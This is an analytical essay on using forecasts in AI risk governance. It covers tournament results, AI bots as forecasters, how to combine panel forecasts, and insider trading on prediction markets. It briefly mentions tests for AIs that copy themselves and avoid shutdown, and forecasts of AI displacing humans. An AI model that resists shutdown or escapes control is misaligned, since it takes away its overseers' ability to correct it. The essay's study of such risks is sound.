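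Some forecasts overestimated the pace of change. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. The 421 volunteers expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth so far. The underestimates concern AI's capabilities and revenue more than its effects on most people's lives.

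Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters now expect AI that outperforms most professionals at desk work in 2047, and the experts expect it in 2050. Both dates assume that such AI arrives this century, which each group considered 80% likely.

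The shift on Metaculus was much larger, with users' average forecast for the arrival of general AI moving from about 50 years away in 2020 to about five years away in 2024. Good forecasters often change their minds, but if they are using all the evidence, nobody should be able to guess the direction of the next change. Years of revisions in one direction suggest that the crowd was slow to use evidence it already had.

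Some of LEAP's long-range questions have a further difficulty, since the panel itself will decide the answer. One asked what share of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. The two can differ, because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the report after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

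### Why the two sides did not converge on extinction

Forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 can't be checked yet, and if a catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to check them. Reaching 2100 safely would be only weak evidence for one forecast over another. If one group gives a 0.12% chance of catastrophe and another gives 20%, a safe outcome is 99.88% likely on the first view and 80% likely on the second, so it would favour the first by only about 1.25 to 1.

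In the 2022 tournament, the correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-range risk was close to zero. Good short-range forecasters disagreed about the long run, so people could not simply defer to them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up project in April and May 2023 that brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants attributed their changes to events outside the project, such as growing political attention to AI.

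Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming, and both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100.

When both sides expect powerful AI, its arrival can't bring their views closer, because an event is evidence for one view over another only if the two views gave it different probabilities beforehand. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI also agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-range indicators.

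The participants therefore looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

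A single question can rarely do much better, because a person's present estimate already averages the estimates she expects to hold later. She must therefore consider any news that would greatly change it unlikely. In the institute's example, a worried participant puts the risk at 25%. She sees a 20% chance of reassuring news that would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and otherwise she would raise it to 29.7%. The average of those two numbers, weighted by their probabilities, is 25%.

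The groups disagreed about how soon powerful AI, once it arrived, would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. No question that resolves by 2030 tests either starting point directly.

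*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the 2022 result reflects people's tendency to look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when an outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. It reports that strong believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and that they overestimated how worried other people were. This may well be part of the explanation. But sceptics face no embarrassing outcome either, and the superforecasters' short-range AI forecasts turned out to be less accurate.

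The two groups also disagree less than a reader might think from the headline numbers. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a severe outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as a collapse in population or wellbeing, and the worried group gave 40%.

LEAP has since asked for forecasts that depend on how fast AI develops. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Forecasts of a less severe event in the same survey can be checked sooner. Experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters 70%, that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Both groups gave a one in four chance that it would happen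 by 2031 if it happened at all.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have become good at short-range forecasting. The better ones break each question into parts, search the news, and combine forecasts from several models.

Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Their lead in summer 2026 was 0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). In at least the spring comparison, Metaculus (2026) picked the ten bots by their final ranking, which slightly favors the bot team. Individual people still took the top four places in the summer ranking.

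*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that in August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. De Neufville works with a company that makes one such system. When the contest ended in September, AI systems took first and second place, the first time an AI had won.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on the institute's own test. But the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it has to extrapolate how they would do today. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems rely on prediction market prices. Good Judgment sells human superforecasting, but *The copier line*, an independent pseudonymous analysis, supports its objection. The analysis found that 442 of 527 forecasters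 on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it.

If that is right, part of the AI systems' skill on these questions comes from human crowds. ForecastBench takes its market questions from four platforms, including RAND's, which is now closed.

Cheap AI forecasters would still remove some of the obstacles the intelligence agencies faced. An office could ask a panel of AI systems hundreds of questions every morning, ask how each answer would change under a different policy, and get written reasons for every forecast. The work could stay on a closed network, and no analyst would have to fear a bad score. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) already presents forecasts from three AI firms, with their reasoning, alongside those of experts and the Metaculus crowd.

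Adding more bots doesn't make their combined forecast more accurate, though. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the best ten did. Many bots run on the same few models, so they probably make the same mistakes, and averaging can't remove a mistake they all share. Bots also have no track record of forecasting catastrophes. Using them to forecast the danger of AI creates a conflict of interest as well, because some of the leading systems come from companies that develop AI, such as Google DeepMind and xAI.

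### Where the forecasts go

Official texts and company policies on AI refer to forecasts, but what triggers action in them is usually a test result or an event.

**The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.** The European Commission published this voluntary code in July 2025. Companies that sign it define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They may give a date range or a probability distribution, and may draw on aggregated forecasts and surveys. They record the estimate and their reasons for it in a safety framework that they share with the EU's AI Office. Stronger safeguards are required when a model reaches a tier, regardless of the date the company forecast. The code also lists forecasts of general trends, such as trends in computing power, as background information that companies can collect about a risk.

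The International AI Safety Report is a review of the evidence, written for governments by independent experts. Its 2026 edition describes several ways AI's abilities might develop by 2030. The report makes no policy recommendations, so its projections inform readers without committing anyone to a course of action.

In its 2023 safety framework, OpenAI promised to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks", as quoted by Epoch AI. The company rated each model's risk in four areas, and those ratings, rather than forecasts, determined whether it could release the model. Outside the company, 421 volunteers gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise to "high" in 2025, and it did. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had staff informally forecast whether further training would improve a model's test results before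 the next full round of testing. Their forecasts could inform decisions about safeguards, but they didn't come from an independent crowd.

**Government work.** RAND researchers used forecasts from RAND's platform in their study of China's chip-making. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after that survey closed, the US government took the clearest recent government action on an AI model when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not count towards the forecast because Anthropic had already released both models.

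## What does this history imply for using forecasts in AI risk governance?

Governments and AI companies mostly act on test results and events, and treat forecasts about AI as background. Whether forecasts should have a larger role depends on what officials would have to do when they receive one. A forecast included in a briefing needs much less legitimacy than one that can halt a company's work.

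### Three uses of a forecast

The most modest use of a forecast is to inform officials, who weigh it with other advice and remain responsible for the decision. The forecasters must be competent and honest. Even for this use, the public must also be able to tolerate how they produce the forecast. DARPA dropped the Policy Analysis Market overnight, although it would only have informed officials.

Under a stronger arrangement, officials must answer a forecast in public. Suppose a standing panel estimates each quarter the chance that an AI system will cause at least 50 deaths within three years. If the estimate doubles, the responsible minister has 60 days to publish either a plan or her reasons for thinking the panel is wrong. She may still do nothing, but the panel can now set her agenda and embarrass her, so the public needs to know who sits on it, who pays them and how they reached the estimate.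 Most of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed favoured a more limited rule of this kind for intelligence analysts.

A forecast can also trigger a rule. A law might forbid companies to train larger models once a panel puts the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. The ban would take effect without a minister's decision, so the panel itself would exercise public power. American courts expect agencies to give reasons for using such power. The Fifth Circuit kept PredictIt open because the CFTC had withdrawn its permission without explaining why. A company ordered to stop training would ask a judge why the government had chosen these forecasters, this question and this way of averaging their forecasts.

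### How the average can decide the policy

Suppose the panel has five members, who put the chance of catastrophe at 1, 2, 8, 20 and 39%. There are several ways to combine these forecasts into one probability for the panel. We could use the median, the mean, or the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together. A fourth method converts the forecasts to odds, takes the geometric mean of those, and converts the result back to a probability.

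| Method | The five forecasts | If the 1% forecaster says 0.01% | If the 39% forecaster says 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Geometric mean | 6.6% | 2.6% | 7.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7.2% | 3.0% | 11.7% |
| Mean | 14% | 13.8% | 24.2% |

With the original forecasts, companies must stop training if the law uses the mean, but may continue if it uses any of the other averages. One person can also move some averages a long way. A single optimist cuts the geometric mean by more than half, and if the law uses the mean, one member who forecasts 51% triggers it even if the other four forecast zero.

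Disputes about AI risk have already centered on this choice between geometric and simple means. In the contest essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates gave a best estimate of about 1.6% for the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. He argued that "means are misleading" when the input probabilities are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. On the effective altruism forum, a commenter understood using the geometric mean as a default but thought the essay was far too confident in it. The reply conceded that there was also a reasonable argument for simple means.

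The case for the simple mean is stronger when an official is deciding how much to spend on prevention. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the true risk is 50% and a 90% chance that it is 0.5%, her expected losses depend on the mean, 5.45%. The geometric mean, weighted the same way, is 0.8%, so budgeting on it would leave her underprepared by a factor of about seven. Bates is right that the lower risk is more likely, but her budget has to account for both possibilities.

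Combining several people's forecasts is harder, because the 39% forecaster may be badly informed, or may want the law to take effect. No theorem determines how much weight he deserves. Using the median keeps him from skewing the panel's forecast, but it also means ignoring him if he is right.

A single member can manipulate even the median. The member whose honest forecast is 8% can trigger the law by saying 11%. If someone eventually scored that forecast, the exaggeration would worsen her expected Brier score by 0.0009, the square of the three-point difference. Scoring keeps forecasters honest when they care only about their scores, but these forecasters would also be helping to decide whether the law is triggered.

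### Who chooses the panel, the questions, the formula and the judge

The choice of panel could matter as much as the choice of average. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the risk of extinction from AI above 1% and the median superforecaster put it below, so a law with a 1% threshold would take effect with a panel of specialists but not with a panel of superforecasters. A legislature, or a regulator that answers to it, should therefore set the conditions for membership. Members could then be drawn at random from everyone who qualifies, much as pollsters using probability sampling stopped letting interviewers choose respondents. Nobody has tried random selection of forecasters on a question of public policy.

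Officials who will use the forecasts should help write the questions, but they shouldn't have the final say on the wording, since a minister could ask only about disasters she expects to avoid. The wording must also specify what the panel should assume the government will do. Suppose the risk is 12% if companies carry on and 6% if a law stops them, and the law takes effect only if the forecast is high enough. A forecast of 12% would trigger the law and lower the risk to 6%, while a forecast of 6% would not trigger it and the risk would be 12%. No forecast can be correct unless the question asks for the risk if the government does nothing.

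The law should specify the averaging formula before anyone submits a forecast. Goldstein's group picked the Good Judgment Project's best method after seeing the results, which did little harm in a research paper. If officials could do the same with a panel's forecasts, they could pick the formula that supported the policy they wanted and present the result as a neutral calculation.

Someone independent of the panel, its sponsor and the AI companies should decide whether forecast events have happened. Kalshi and its customers disagreed over whether a leader who died had "left office". That dispute was about money, but a similar one could determine whether a company may release a product. Nobody could rule on a forecast of extinction, so nobody could ever learn whether a law triggered by that forecast had taken effect for good reason.

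For these reasons, a forecast of catastrophe is a poor trigger for safeguards. A measured result, such as a model passing a test for dangerous capabilities, involves fewer choices that people can dispute. Forecasts can instead estimate when a model will pass the test, so that the safeguards are ready in time.

### Which of the old objections carry over

The objection to betting on catastrophe is the easiest to avoid, because a panel can forecast AI disasters without cash, as the volunteers in the ACE tournament did with wars. Cash would also work badly for the gravest risk, human extinction. Nobody would be alive to collect on a "Yes" contract, so a buyer could profit only by reselling it, and the price would be a poor measure of the risk. For smaller disasters, the danger is that someone who can cause the event, such as a hacker planning an attack with AI, could bet on it.

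OpenAI has already fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company hasn't named the employee or described the trades. It had recently made its ban on such bets explicit, according to Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026). Semafor contacted more than 100 businesses, including law firms and banks, and found that few had explicit rules.

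Unusual Whales, a firm that analyses trading data, flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket wallets as suspicious, all on events connected with OpenAI since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new wallets bet $309,486 in total on the right outcome. Two days after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, another new wallet bet that he would return, won more than $16,000 and never bet again. This doesn't prove that the bettors had inside information, because Unusual Whales picked the wallets partly for being new and making large bets, and people acting on a rumour would look much the same.

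Prosecutors have brought a much larger case against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer who they say used an internal tool marked "Google Confidential" and traded on Polymarket as "AlphaRaccoon". According to the Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, he risked about $2.75 million between mid-October and early December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. The charges, unsealed on 27 May 2026, are commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The CFTC sued him the same day. *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise, calls the case the first against an employee of a public company.

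Google put Spagnuolo on leave and told CBS News that all employees could use the tool, which held marketing material (*Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*). Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that in September he asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that he was just gambling. The allegations remain unproven.

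None of these bets is known to have concerned a danger from AI. But employees also learn about safety decisions before the public does, and people can bet on those decisions. On 10 October 2026, Polymarket's traders gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*, 2026). On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Wright, *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, 2026). Nobody has alleged insider trading on that market, but some staff must have known about the delay before the public did. To bet on that knowledge, a trader would have needed rules that settled whether a delay counts as a pause.

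A confidential channel for reporting dangers would serve a regulator better than a prediction market whose prices reflect inside information, because the regulator would learn what the danger is and competitors would not see the report. An unpaid forecasting panel removes the profit from insider betting, though a panellist who works at an AI company could still leak secrets through her forecasts.

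Manipulation is a bigger worry with AI than it was with presidential elections, because the markets are small relative to the companies they concern. In early November 2026, traders had staked or exchanged only $319,365 on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a market on a company that they expected to be worth more than $1.5 trillion. A large firm could distort a market of that size for less than it spends on an advertisement. Rasooly and Rozzi found that markets with more trading and those with outside estimates resisted false prices better, but markets on obscure AI safety questions tend to have neither advantage. If the forecasts came from an unpaid panel, a company would more likely try to influence who gets a seat.

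AI risk forecasting faces almost the same risk from depending on one funder as earlier forecasting institutions did. When Coefficient Giving announced the end of its Forecasting Fund, it also said it expected to support fewer proposals on AI and forecasting than it had planned. AI forecasts are also open to accusations of bias. Whether AI companies or people already worried about AI pay for a panel, critics will say the funder bought the forecast.

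Distrust of unexplained numbers is the hardest objection to design around, because a forecaster who estimates a 3% chance of extinction often can't give an explanation that would persuade someone who thinks the chance is one in a million.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), make the fullest version of this complaint in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They begin with legitimacy, arguing that a government, unlike a horse-racing tipster, owes people reasons when it limits their freedom, and can't give any if its forecasters have none. They apply this especially to burdensome measures such as restrictions on releasing AI models openly. The premise is sound, but it also applies to inaction, because people who never agreed to run a risk are entitled to know why the government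 allowed it.

Next they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

1. **From past cases.** An insurer estimates a driver's risk from similar drivers. For extinction by AI there are no similar cases, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that the substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, reveal nothing about whether people would lose control of a superintelligent machine.
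2. **From a theory.** Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be. Nobody has an equation like that for technology and politics.
3. **From judgement.** The forecaster offers a number and asks for trust. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI specialists ranged from 0.25% to 12% on extinction by 2100, and a quarter of superforecasters were so close to zero that the chart could not show the difference.

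They concede that the lack of similar cases is a matter of degree, since no event repeats exactly. Later evidence mostly supports them on this point. In the 2023 project that brought worried forecasters and sceptics together, each side's answer depended largely on which historical comparison it chose.

Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons not to trust a forecaster on AI risk because of a good record elsewhere. Skill at forecasting elections may not transfer to AI, and no realistic record would reveal that a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They compare two hypothetical forecasters, one who always gives the true probability and one who does the same but never goes below 1%. They estimate that showing the first is better would take about a hundred million questions under a logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

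Those enormous numbers assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the questions hides the difference between them. If both answer the same questions, they give identical forecasts on 99 out of 100 and most of the luck cancels out. About 80,000 questions would then be enough under the Brier score, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with less than a 1% chance. Asking 1,000 rare-event questions would be a large but feasible programme. It would still not show who is right about one-in-a-million risks or answer the objection that skill may not transfer.

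They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People join the field because they think AI is powerful, and in some circles a high estimate signals commitment. The logarithmic score, which Metaculus uses, gives an infinite penalty to someone who says 0% about an event that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to lean high. But leaning high can be correct. A forecaster who thinks the risk is probably 0.5% but might be 50% should report the average weighted by how likely she thinks each figure is, which is well above 0.5%.

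Selection can also make forecasts too low. The superforecasters underestimated AI's progress by more than the specialists did, yet Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters' lower risk estimates more if they had to choose. Their essay deliberately omits reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom.

Finally, they fear how officials will use the numbers. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify stopping AI development, so guessing 1% instead of 0.01% could have enormous consequences. Officials may also misjudge how large a probability is. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

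The podcast Doom Debates quickly responded with *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), which accused the essay of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something given their evidence. This criticism fails because Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events. A reader's comment under the essay raises a stronger objection, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor know that restricting AI is unnecessary and likely to make things worse if nobody can estimate the risk.

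The main argument for numerical forecasts is that an official who refuses to estimate a probability still acts as if she had one. If a safeguard costs $1 billion and would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth, it is worth buying when that chance is above 0.1%. An official who turns it down either thinks the chance is lower or doubts the other figures, and nobody can tell which unless she writes down her estimates. Describing the risk in words doesn't solve this problem, as the vague intelligence reports showed.

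Another reader raised a problem that quantifying the risk doesn't solve. To choose a policy, an official needs to know how much it would lower the risk compared with a baseline in which nobody acts. That baseline is easy to describe for asteroids. AI companies, however, make their systems controllable partly because customers want products that work, so it is hard even to describe a world with powerful AI and no safety effort.

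Narayanan and Kapoor argue convincingly that a forecast of extinction should not trigger a rule. Their case against showing officials such forecasts is weaker, provided the forecasts come with the range of estimates and the reasons behind them, and they praise the 2022 tournament for its transparency. They also accept forecasts of nearer milestones but warn about how those milestones are defined. For example, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question measured parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

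### Designing a forecasting body for AI

The proposal with the best evidence is to keep people from betting money on deaths. Contracts on killing angered senators in both 2003 and 2026, while years of unpaid forecasting on wars did not, and the unpaid forecasts were good. Such a rule protects a forecasting institution from only one kind of attack. RAND's platform closed even though no money was staked on its forecasts and it had no known opponents.

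Moderate evidence supports publishing forecasters' reasons, because readers in the intelligence agencies asked for reasons and learned from them. It is doubtful that publishing them helps a forecasting institution survive, since RAND's platform collected reasons and still closed. Readers may also learn little from the reasons given for forecasts of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor read those from the 2022 tournament and found much the same speculation that anyone might offer.

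The case for requiring a named office to respond to forecasts rests partly on conjecture. The supporting evidence is that the classified market ended because no office wanted it. But Britain's Cosmic Bazaar had an owner and ended too, and nobody has tested a legal duty to respond. Officials could satisfy such a duty with a standard paragraph, as opponents of compulsory citation feared. Limiting the duty to large changes in a few forecasts might make that less likely.

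The Federation of American Scientists suggests gentler steps, including a simple way for policymakers to request forecasts and a way to write new questions quickly in a crisis. It wants forecasts to supplement ordinary analysis, not replace it. Its most useful idea is a regular review of how forecasts affected decisions and what happened afterwards. The memo quotes Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, as saying that one percentage point of extra accuracy could be worth tens of billions of dollars in decisions as costly as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Nobody has measured such a gain, and a review would at least begin to produce the evidence funders have asked for.

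Having several funders is sensible but unproven, since RAND had more than one and its platform still closed. A multi-year budget set in law would probably protect a forecasting body better, as it protects weather services, while having several funders would help its reputation more than its survival.

Short-range indicators seem unlikely to settle the argument about long-range risk, though many people hope they will. Even one of the best indicators in the 2023 project would barely have narrowed the gap between the two sides. Indicators are still worth forecasting because officials can prepare for a dangerous ability that is likely within two years even if they disagree about the risk by 2100.

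Scoring failures openly has one good precedent, the 1948 inquiry that helped pollsters recover after predicting the wrong president. The Forecasting Research Institute has also published how badly its participants underestimated AI. Interviews with intelligence analysts suggest that publishing scores for named individuals would deter some of the officials a panel needs, so a public body could publish the panel's combined score and give members their own scores privately. It should set the scoring dates in advance so that nobody can postpone a bad result.
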